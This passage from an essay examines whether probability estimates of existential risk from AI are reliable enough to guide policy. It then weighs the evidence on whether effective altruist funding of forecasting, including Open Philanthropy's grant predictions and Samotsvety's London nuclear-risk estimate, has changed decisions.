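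Published estimates also influence later ones. If a prominent thinker says 5%, others may start from 5% and adjust, until 5% looks like the consensus. One EA Forum commenter noticed that FRI's tournament had given participants a list of seven earlier forecasts and expert surveys on AI risk, four of which were 5%. When the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*, he tried to prevent this kind of deference by warning readers that the numbers were meant only to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the worry that people could anchor on them anyway.

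Ranking dangers by estimated risk also introduces a bias, because the top-ranked danger tends to be there partly because its risk was overestimated. titotal (2026) applies this "optimizer's curse" to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* If five dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%, and each estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, equally often too high and too low, at least one danger will be estimated at 1% in 31 cases out of 32. In those cases, a funder who supports the top-ranked cause will pick an overestimated one. The effect is strongest for the dangers people know least about. titotal calls his analysis non-rigorous, and it can't show that AI in particular is overestimated.

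He concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than enlighten them. The problems he describes explain why the estimates differ so widely, but some bias them upward and others downward, so they don't justify treating the risk as tiny. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* finds no single best way to quantify existential risks, but reports that people in the field still often cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. It recommends wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

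### A range instead of a number

Some people who accept the use of probabilities doubt that the evidence about AI can support a single number. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, gives the example of someone asking whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, but it might also come too early to help or let less careful developers get ahead. After much thought, this person can't say that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, or that the two are equally likely. DiGiovanni thinks they may reasonably hold a range, such as 45% to 65%, without a best guess inside it.

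To test whether this differs from ordinary uncertainty, he adds a little evidence. Suppose she gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and the number then rises to 40,000. If she had thought a pause exactly as likely to help as to harm, the extra signatures should tip her towards a pause. If she holds a range of probabilities instead, both ends move up slightly, but the range still includes numbers above and below 50%.

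Using a range of probabilities also changes decisions. Under the rule DiGiovanni uses, a person prefers one option on the basis of its consequences only if it does better under every probability in her range. If a safety law is worth its cost only when the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, someone whose range runs from 0.1% to 10% can't decide on that basis whether to support it. She has to turn to other considerations, such as moral duties. The objection therefore doesn't support confidently rejecting the law because the evidence is poor.

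DiGiovanni discusses GJP's results because other effective altruists had used them against this view. They argued that if forecasters who give exact numbers beat chance on murky political questions, people should trust their best guesses on other murky questions. He replies that nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are calibrated about the far future, and that people also can't determine precisely how far to extrapolate from geopolitics. This is consistent with Friedman and colleagues' work on rounding, which found limits to useful precision even on questions that closed within months.

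The ends of a range are arbitrary too, since nobody can say why it should stop at 45% and not at 42%. DiGiovanni admits this but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number. Ranges are also harder to score. Nobody can give "0.1% to 10%" a Brier score without first picking a number from it, so people who answer in ranges avoid much of the accountability that made forecasting tournaments attractive.

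### The case for numbers anyway

Molly Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the EA Forum centers on accountability. She also argues that numbers help people communicate and reason about things without clear precedent. She worked for Metaculus and had previously worked for FRI, so her employers had a stake in the debate.

Hickman points out that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Both remarks depend on how large the risk is, but neither includes a number, so readers may interpret "negligible" very differently.

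Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, for example, thought her 15% estimate of the risk from AI made her an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, which implies a limit near 0.015%. Their point about misunderstanding is fair, but readers can see how far their view is from Khan's only because both sides gave figures.

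Hickman illustrates her argument with two people who put the risk from AI at one in a million and at 10%. She suggests that if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might move to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put the overall risk at one in 100,000 or more. The error somewhat helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely".

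Her best example is the Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks *Foreign Policy* reported that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, Joe Biden called an invasion a distinct possibility and Al Jazeera published an article saying it wouldn't happen. A reader would have done better to follow the Metaculus forecast. But the question was settled in less than three months, and there had been many earlier invasions, so the example mainly supports a kind of forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

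Nuclear war is a closer comparison. Hickman cites James Acton, who wrote for Metaculus that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today is about as hard as predicting the 2024 American election from the results of elections before 1804. He thinks people should still try, because trying makes them ask what would raise the risk, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. For AI, too, Hickman cares less about the exact p(doom) than about the warning signs forecasters identify while estimating it.

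FRI has tried to find such signs. In a follow-up to the tournament, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Still, a list of agreed tests would let a government know in advance which events should worry it, without adopting anybody's estimate.

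Hickman also wants to judge people by their record, and suggests trusting somebody less about AI if its progress keeps surprising them. That is sensible for near-term questions, but for extinction the evidence so far is discouraging. In FRI's tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to their long-range estimates. Ezra Karger, who commented on a draft of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, makes a more modest case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks that if people are going to keep discussing existential risks, it is useful to record forecasts and see how beliefs about the dangers change, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to that.

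### Ignorance and policy

Commenters under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against taking precautions. One asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The same reader liked their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought policies should also help if it is high. Another commenter repeated an example that they thought came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which governments receive reliable news that aliens will arrive in twenty years. The commenter argued that governments should prepare even though they would have no precedents or theory to guide them.

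This is a strong reply, because choosing not to regulate is also a decision made under uncertainty. If the risk of everyone dying is 1%, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, and if it is 0.01%, it is about 800,000. Neither figure is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing, but they reject restrictions on development and only promise to give their reasons in a future essay. They are more convincing about extreme measures, because the case for stopping AI development altogether depends on which number is right, and the people affected could reasonably ask why they should accept the higher one.

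Another reader objected, on grounds unrelated to scoring, that policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. With asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody intervened, then estimate how much a deflection system would reduce it. With climate change, we have a reasonably clear picture of a world without cuts in emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems reliable and controllable in order to sell them. The objection applies equally to high and low estimates of p(doom), and it is a good reason to prefer forecasts about specific measures.

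In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor again rejected estimates of existential risk as a basis for policy and argued for making society resilient to many possible outcomes.

### What the superforecaster label adds

In February 2024, a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Lifland raised a narrower concern in a comment on Tereick's announcement of Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme. He had heard people say that superforecasters' probabilities are worth having because being "backed by science" makes them look more credible. He wrote that he had no airtight argument against this, but that it felt "slimy" to him because he thought effective altruists overrated superforecasters' opinions.

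Lifland could easily have claimed the status he was criticising. He guessed that roughly 30 to 60% of full-time AI-safety staff would qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time. He also noted that almost any intellectual job involves forecasting. A grantmaker predicts what an organisation will do with the money, and most people would expect her to do this better than a superforecaster. A chess master is better than a superforecaster at predicting the best move. Lifland thought questions that involve a lot of specialised detail favour specialists, and he wasn't sure where long-range AI questions fall between geopolitics and chess.

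His complaint is about the label, but most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to anyone who makes claims about AI decades from now. The lack of precedents and theory is as much a problem for Hinton, Hubinger and the heads of AI companies as it is for superforecasters. It is also a problem for people who say the danger is remote without giving a number. The difficulty of scoring rare events matters only for very small probabilities, and the argument about legitimacy applies only to governments.

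The label also implies that science has shown these people's estimates to be better than other people's. GJP is evidence for that on questions that closed within about a year. On the settled questions from FRI's tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts overall and less accurate on AI. There is no evidence that they are better at estimating the chance of extinction by 2100. Someone who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% to dismiss the danger is therefore relying on authority earned on other questions, as is someone who cites the forecasting records of the AI 2027 team to stress it.

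Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give superforecasters some of this authority. They write that anyone who uses the tournament's numbers should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because past research shows that specialists do worse than trained forecasters. Leech and Yagudin's review of that research gives little support to such a general claim.

Without the label, the tournament's forecasts are the considered opinions of people who spent months on the subject and wrote down their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers can make some use of forecasts presented that way. They praise FRI's report for showing how its forecasters reasoned, and say governments should ignore surveys that publish only an average. AI Impacts' survey of researchers does worst by that standard, because it publishes thousands of answers with little of the reasoning behind them.

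Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to make more predictions about AI's next steps, because a record of predicting those would be evidence of skill, but they think the questions have to be worth answering. More than 1,300 Metaculus users gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy, because Metaculus defined the match by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI, even though such questions are harder to word.

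## Has forecasting improved effective altruists' decisions?

A forecast is useful to a funder only if it leads her to make a better decision. Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked trader on the prediction site Manifold, thinks this has hardly ever happened in effective altruism. He posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the EA Forum on 25 April 2026, less than a month after Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund. Many of those who replied make or fund forecasts.

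### A tool in search of a problem

Abramovitch argues that forecasting enthusiasts, like blockchain enthusiasts, started with a tool and looked for problems it might solve, rather than choosing a tool to suit a problem. If forecasts were useful, he would expect funders to pay teams of forecasters, or subsidise markets, to answer particular questions. Most of the money has gone to platforms, tournaments and software instead.

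Abramovitch accepts that the first few grants may have made sense as "hits-based giving", in which a funder backs many long shots because one great success can make up for all the failures. But a funder who reasons this way has to look for the successes and stop if there aren't any. As successes in other causes, he lists hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charity and several AI laws that passed or nearly passed. He knows of very little evidence, however, that forecasts have led anyone to make better decisions.

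Abramovitch thinks the funding has continued for cultural reasons. Effective altruists and rationalists enjoy betting on their beliefs and being right when others are wrong, and forecasting lets them do both. It also feels productive, because a trader who moves the price on an AI question from 57% to 53% can believe she has improved the world's knowledge. He compares forecasting to board games, which he also likes but doesn't claim do any good.

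The field's dependence on charity doesn't prove that its forecasts are useless. Tereick points out that others can copy a better method for free. Forecasts could therefore be useful but still need charitable funding because nobody can profit from them.

One participant in the dispute, who has sold internal prediction markets to companies and governments since 2006, offered another explanation. Of his more than 150 clients, he says, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He saw managers welcome forecasts that supported their plans and ignore accurate ones about late launches, overspent budgets and unhappy customers, because acting on those would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. He has a commercial reason to say his product worked, but less reason to say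 his clients ignored it. If he is right, Abramovitch is correct that decisions mostly didn't change, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't have helped.

### What forecasters say they influenced

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He shares many of Abramovitch's concerns and says forecasting research has had far less impact than he had dreamed of. But he says FRI has informed some very important decisions. It has worked with AI companies on their scaling policies, in which a company sets out the safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. It has also advised senior American national-security officials, and its researchers have presented to the Congressional Budget Office and the British government's science department. Most of the details are confidential, so FRI shows its case studies to funders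 and lets them judge.

He can describe one example publicly. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that people's disagreements about AI's effects weren't really about progress on those benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says FRI heard that the tournament helped inspire this, and the public call for proposals cites the tournament.

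This is the best-documented of FRI's claims, because the decision is public and the funder cited the research. But a funder worried about AI might have issued much the same call without the tournament, since AI researchers could see for themselves that few test questions were still difficult for models. The funder also funds FRI, so neither is a disinterested source on how much the research influenced the decision.

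Rosenberg's other public evidence consists mostly of citations. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND and the *New York Times* have all cited FRI's work, and FRI sets itself targets for prominent citations. The citations are evidence that people read the research, but not that anyone acted on it or that it was right. People spent years citing, for example, the claim that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by 30%.

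One commenter considered the AI companies' scaling policies poor and guessed that they would have been the same without FRI, but also feared that advice from people who thought extinction from AI very unlikely had made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work in this area has mostly dealt with AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to agree.

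The Swift Centre, the forecasting consultancy, faced a similar objection. Its representative said it had helped AI companies with decisions and was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. Abramovitch replied that helping the companies felt "likely net negative" to him. People who disagree about what AI companies should do will also disagree about whether it is good for those companies to be better informed.

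In another EA Forum discussion, *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, one participant asked what evidence would be enough, and added that anyone who dismisses forecasts for shifting a decision by 1 or 2% should be equally sceptical of most research. Another proposed counting the decisions that forecasts "determined" rather than merely "informed", and gave the ban on leaded petrol as an example of a policy that research had determined. "Informed" is too weak a test, since it could include a minister who read a forecast and ignored it. But "determined" is too strict, because a small piece of evidence may change the choice of a funder who is almost evenly split between two projects, and that choice may matter a great deal.

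### The process or the number

Some defenders of forecasting value the work of producing a forecast more than the resulting probability. The Founders Pledge employee who investigated its grant to a think tank reported in a comment that people interviewed there held this view. The comment distinguishes research on calibration, attempts to spread forecasting through new platforms, efforts to build it into influential institutions, and forecasts that anyone can use. The employee thinks the case for funding is strongest for the work with institutions, because a funder would be paying for an organisation that has to state its beliefs and check them later. Abramovitch thinks enough time has passed to judge the results, but the employee disagrees.

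The Swift Centre's representative similarly argued that forecasting improves how a group reasons and communicates, and that it works significantly better than asking two or three of your smartest friends. The representative agreed with Abramovitch that funders had spent too much, mostly on platforms and research, but complained that they had never paid for direct work with decision-makers.

GJP's results give this defence only limited support. GJP showed that training, teamwork and good pooling make forecasts more accurate, but it produced no evidence that writing questions improves an organisation's thinking, because IARPA wrote the questions and the volunteers only answered them. If the value of forecasting is mostly in the process, someone needs to test whether that process helps.

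The economist Eva Vivalt, who is involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, described a use for forecasts in which the exact number matters. A researcher planning an experiment has to guess how large the effect will be to decide how many people to include. The number of people needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so if the true effect is half the guess, the experiment needs four times as many. Vivalt says that pooling people's forecasts cuts the mean squared error by about 60%, and that further adjustments remove about 60% of what is left, which would bring the total reduction to about 84%. Five forecasts provide much of the benefit of pooling.

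Without the forecasts, researchers would still have to guess, so the comparison is unusually clear. But Vivalt's figures measure forecast errors, not how much money better-designed experiments saved. She is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. She expects that most of the large organisations interested in forecasts won't do anything substantive with them.

### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants

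Effective altruist funders have kept the longest records of forecasts connected to decisions. According to *Internal Forecasts*, Open Philanthropy began recording such forecasts in early 2016, around the time of its first grant to Tetlock. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that a campaign group will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. They later mark each prediction true or false, usually when they consider renewing the grant.

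*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reported the first results. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (GiveWell 2024) describes GiveWell's smaller review of its own grant predictions.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2016 to March 2022 | GiveWell, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 2,850 | 660 |
| Marked true or false | 743 (26%) | 198 (30%) |
| A group of unlikely events | Average forecast 6%, 12% happened | Average forecast 17%, 25% happened |

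Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated, except when they were more than 90% sure. They made eight such predictions, and only five came true. If each had a 90% chance, five or fewer would come true about 4% of the time, but one result that unlikely is not very surprising among ten groups of predictions. The ten groups together give stronger evidence of overconfidence. After a reader noticed that the forecasts leaned towards overconfidence at both ends of the scale, a line fitted through the calibration graph had a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, with 95% confidence, where 1 would be perfect.

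Open Philanthropy's average Brier score was 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. GJP's untrained volunteers scored about 0.21 in their first year, but on different questions and with the chance to update their forecasts. Almost all of Open Philanthropy's error came from poor resolution, which Prieto puts at 0.037. Subtracting that from 0.25 gives 0.213, so perfect calibration would have improved the score by only about 0.004. A forecaster could match this resolution by sorting the predictions into two equal groups, one in which about 70% came true and one in which about 32% did. Forecasts with this resolution help only a little in choosing between grants.

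The staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, which may explain the weak resolution. They also chose which predictions to make and scored them themselves. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because the grants were still active, and these may differ from the scored ones. GJP's volunteers couldn't choose or grade their questions, so Open Philanthropy's result is weaker evidence of skill than a similar score in the tournament would be.

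No published evidence shows that any of these predictions changed a grant. Staff wrote them alongside recommendations they had already reached, and the scores came years later, so the scores could only influence later grants. A reader who asked how the predictions affected decisions was told that they were probably one piece of evidence among others. Without them, Open Philanthropy would most likely have made nearly all the same grants but known less about its staff's overconfidence. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions to test and refine their judgment.

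The exercise led GiveWell to start planning training and a yearly review, though it didn't change any grants. Staff discovered that they had sometimes predicted the results of analyses that they then didn't carry out in time. For example, in January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate a water-chlorination programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In April 2023, they still didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that it and its partners were often too optimistic about timelines. It might have noticed the delays without assigning probabilities, but it had to look at 198 predictions together to see the pattern.

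### Paying for forecasts of American aid

GiveWell has also tried to state in advance whether a forecast would change a decision. In March 2025, while the United States was cutting foreign aid, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy evenly split the cost of a $144,000 contract with Good Judgment (GiveWell 2025). About two dozen superforecasters estimated future American spending on global health, HIV and malaria, and contributions to two international health funds. If they forecast large cuts, GiveWell might investigate the funding gaps or become more selective about its other grants.

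GiveWell recorded a 20% chance that the $72,000 it was spending on the forecasts would lead it to make at least one different grant decision by March 2026. It was already consulting subject specialists and could follow the news of the cuts. As of December 2025, it had not recorded the result.

With a 20% chance of changing a decision, the $72,000 contract would break even if that change did as much good as an extra $360,000 ($72,000 / 0.2) spent on GiveWell's usual grants. For a $5 million grant, the new choice would need to be about 7% more effective than the original. GiveWell's page includes the figures needed for this calculation, but not the calculation itself. Another reason GiveWell gives for the contract is that other organisations could use the forecasts, but nobody has reported whether they did.

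### Ten hours in London

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety used forecasts to advise people on the danger of staying in London, a city it chose partly because many effective altruists live there. Samotsvety (2022) combined forecasts that eight people made between 6 and 10 March. The combined forecasts gave a 0.067% chance that a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would kill at least one person in the next month, and roughly a 0.01% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London.

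Samotsvety put a Londoner's risk of death at about 24 in a million. Someone with fifty years to live has about 438,000 hours left, so staying would lose them 10.5 hours on average, which the group rounded to ten. Leaving the city would also take time, through disruption to work and general hassle, so the group did not recommend that people evacuate.

The advice didn't depend on a very precise estimate. If someone would lose 40 hours by going away for a month, the risk could have been nearly four times as high and they should still have stayed. But the eight forecasters' individual estimates differed by far more than that, from less than a minute to about two days, a range of nearly 3,000 to one. On the highest estimate, the same person should have left.

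In October, Samotsvety (2022) raised its estimate of the risk of a strike on London to about 0.02% over the next one to three months, and put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. It guessed that readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours by staying in London. Even if a strike were certain to kill everyone in the city, someone with fifty years left would lose only about 88 hours from a 0.02% risk, so the top of the range must reflect a higher risk or a higher value for the years lost. Samotsvety warned that the result depended on many choices about method and provided a template for readers to enter their own figures. Many people would stay if the loss were 2 hours and leave if it were 300, so the calculation helped them see which assumptions mattered but did not settle whether to leave.

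Scoblic (2022), in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, called the reasoning behind the March estimate questionable. He objected that breaking the problem into steps helped less than it seemed to, because the first step, a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, had no more historical precedent than a strike on London. He also worried that describing nuclear war in terms of lost hours would make it sound tame and put policymakers off probabilities altogether. Events since then can't settle the first objection, which is about accuracy, because London was almost certain to survive on any of the group's estimates.

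Samotsvety's forecast is still the clearest example of using the method to answer a question that effective altruists faced. The advice was to stay in London, and most Londoners stayed without having read it. It would have affected only the few who were thinking of leaving, and no one has published a count of them. If it persuaded a hundred people not to spend 40 hours each on a month away, it saved about 3,000 hours after allowing for the risk of staying. If all its readers were going to stay anyway, it saved them some worry at most.

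### Cultured meat and careers

Abramovitch's critics offered cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, as an example of forecasting that changed how funders spent money. One commenter thought that people in animal welfare were generally too optimistic about it. The commenter also thought that work by Open Philanthropy and others on how hard it would be to produce had "plausibly" led funders to allocate millions of dollars better, because they had good alternatives such as campaigns against cages. If so, forecasting may have helped to free from cages some of the hens that Abramovitch counts in favour of other causes.

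But the evidence is one person's impression. The commenter didn't name any grant that funders had refused or redirected, and an investigation of whether factories can grow cells cheaply may rely more on engineering than on Tetlock's methods. Another commenter, who was involved in evaluating this research, doubted that it had moved opinion in the right direction. Without the forecasts, funders might have spent more on cultured meat, or the industry's slow progress might have put them off anyway.

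AI forecasts have probably affected more people, by influencing their choice of work. Rosenberg points out that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, bases its advice partly on when powerful AI is expected. He adds that forecasts such as AI 2027 have shaped public discussion. Some people may well have left university early or changed fields as a result. But nobody can yet say whether they chose well, and many would have heard anyway that AI was coming soon from the companies building it.

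The form of the forecast matters too, because planning around a headline median can lead to a worse choice than considering the full range of probabilities. Suppose someone can start work on AI safety now or first take a four-year doctorate that would make her twice as useful. If her work matters only until powerful AI arrives, the doctorate is better when she has more than eight years. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will arrive in four years and a 40% chance that it will take twenty, her median is four years, which suggests that she should start now. But starting now gives her an average of 10.4 useful years, while the doctorate gives her the equivalent of 12.8.

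Eli Lifland, who helps run the yearly survey of AI forecasts, says it is meant to show people how fast AI is moving compared with what they expected, and which forecasters are doing well. He doesn't claim that it guides decisions directly. He called his decision to run the 2026 survey borderline, even though it took him only 18 hours to set up. He is more enthusiastic about work like AI 2027, because he thinks its main value comes from new ways of thinking about the problem rather than from particular numbers.

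Forecasting has also helped employers find people. As examples, a supporter of continued funding named Joel Becker (another former leader on Manifold, who joined METR) and Lifland himself. One sceptical reader suspected that such people would have succeeded anyway. A lawyer then said that he could never have got involved with Epoch AI if he hadn't been one of Metaculus's best forecasters. Someone objected that he had only used a forecasting record to get forecasting work, but he said that most of his report for Epoch AI was research of other kinds. This is only one anecdote, but the lawyer could at least say what would have happened without his forecasting record.

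### Who has a stake

Most of the people who gave evidence for forecasting earn money or status from it. Rosenberg disclosed in his reply that he runs FRI. The Swift Centre sells forecasting advice, and the Founders Pledge employee is a superforecaster whose organisation pays for such work. Vivalt disclosed her unpaid tie to the prediction platform. Abramovitch told Rosenberg that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it.

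The sceptics have interests too. Abramovitch works at Mechanize, which Ege Erdil helped to found, and spends much of his free time on animal welfare, including grantmaking. That cause could gain if effective altruists stopped paying for forecasting, although one commenter noted that most of the money comes from budgets for AI and the long-term future. But Abramovitch points out that his own standing as a forecaster would rise if people valued forecasting more. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) argues that prediction markets are hard to connect to real decisions and may turn into casinos, and discloses that a grant related to his newsletter won't be renewed.

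Rosenberg's strongest claims rest on confidential evidence, so outsiders have to rely on what FRI and its funders say about them. None of this shows that anybody is wrong.

### What a fair test would measure

In a fair test, a funder's staff would write down what they intended to do before seeing a forecast, then read it and write down their choice again. Knowing the share of choices that changed would make most of the argument about what "informed" means unnecessary. That share could also be compared with the money and volunteer time spent on forecasting. Abramovitch thinks effective altruists have used volunteers' time very freely.

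Forecasts can change decisions for the worse, so the test would also have to track how the decisions turned out. Suppose that half of a funder's grants succeed without forecasts, and that forecasts change one decision in ten, raising the success rate of those decisions from 50% to 70%. The overall success rate would rise only from 50% to 52%. If the funder randomly provided forecasts for half of its decisions, it would need about 9,800 grants in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

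The funder could do much better by tossing a coin only when a forecast changed somebody's mind, to decide whether to follow the original choice or the revised one. It would then compare 50% with 70%, which takes about 90 grants on each side. If forecasts changed one decision in ten, the funder would need about 1,800 decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff attached between three and eight predictions to each write-up, so their 2,850 predictions probably covered between 350 and 950 grants over six years. Several funders would therefore have to pool their results. They might accept a coin toss more easily for close calls, which are also the decisions that a forecast is most likely to change.

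The comparison also has to include what a sensible person would do without a forecasting platform. Abramovitch thinks that asking three smart people would be more useful than most markets on long-range questions, so one group of staff should do that. Another group should write questions, argue and state their own probabilities, but never see a pooled forecast. If they did as well as the group that saw pooled forecasts, the Founders Pledge employee would be right about the value of the process, and funders could stop paying for greater accuracy.

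Rosenberg wants evaluators to compare FRI with think tanks and with research groups that publish data for everyone, since the benefits of all such work are spread thinly and hard to measure. This comparison is fair as long as the think tanks face the same test. The test would still miss some of what forecasters hope to achieve, such as a better public understanding of how fast AI is moving, and it can't show whether a decision about human extinction was right. But most of the decisions in this dispute are about ordinary grants, jobs and policies, which funders can follow. A funder who doesn't want to randomize could at least do what GiveWell did in 2025 and record how likely a forecast is to change a decision before paying for it.
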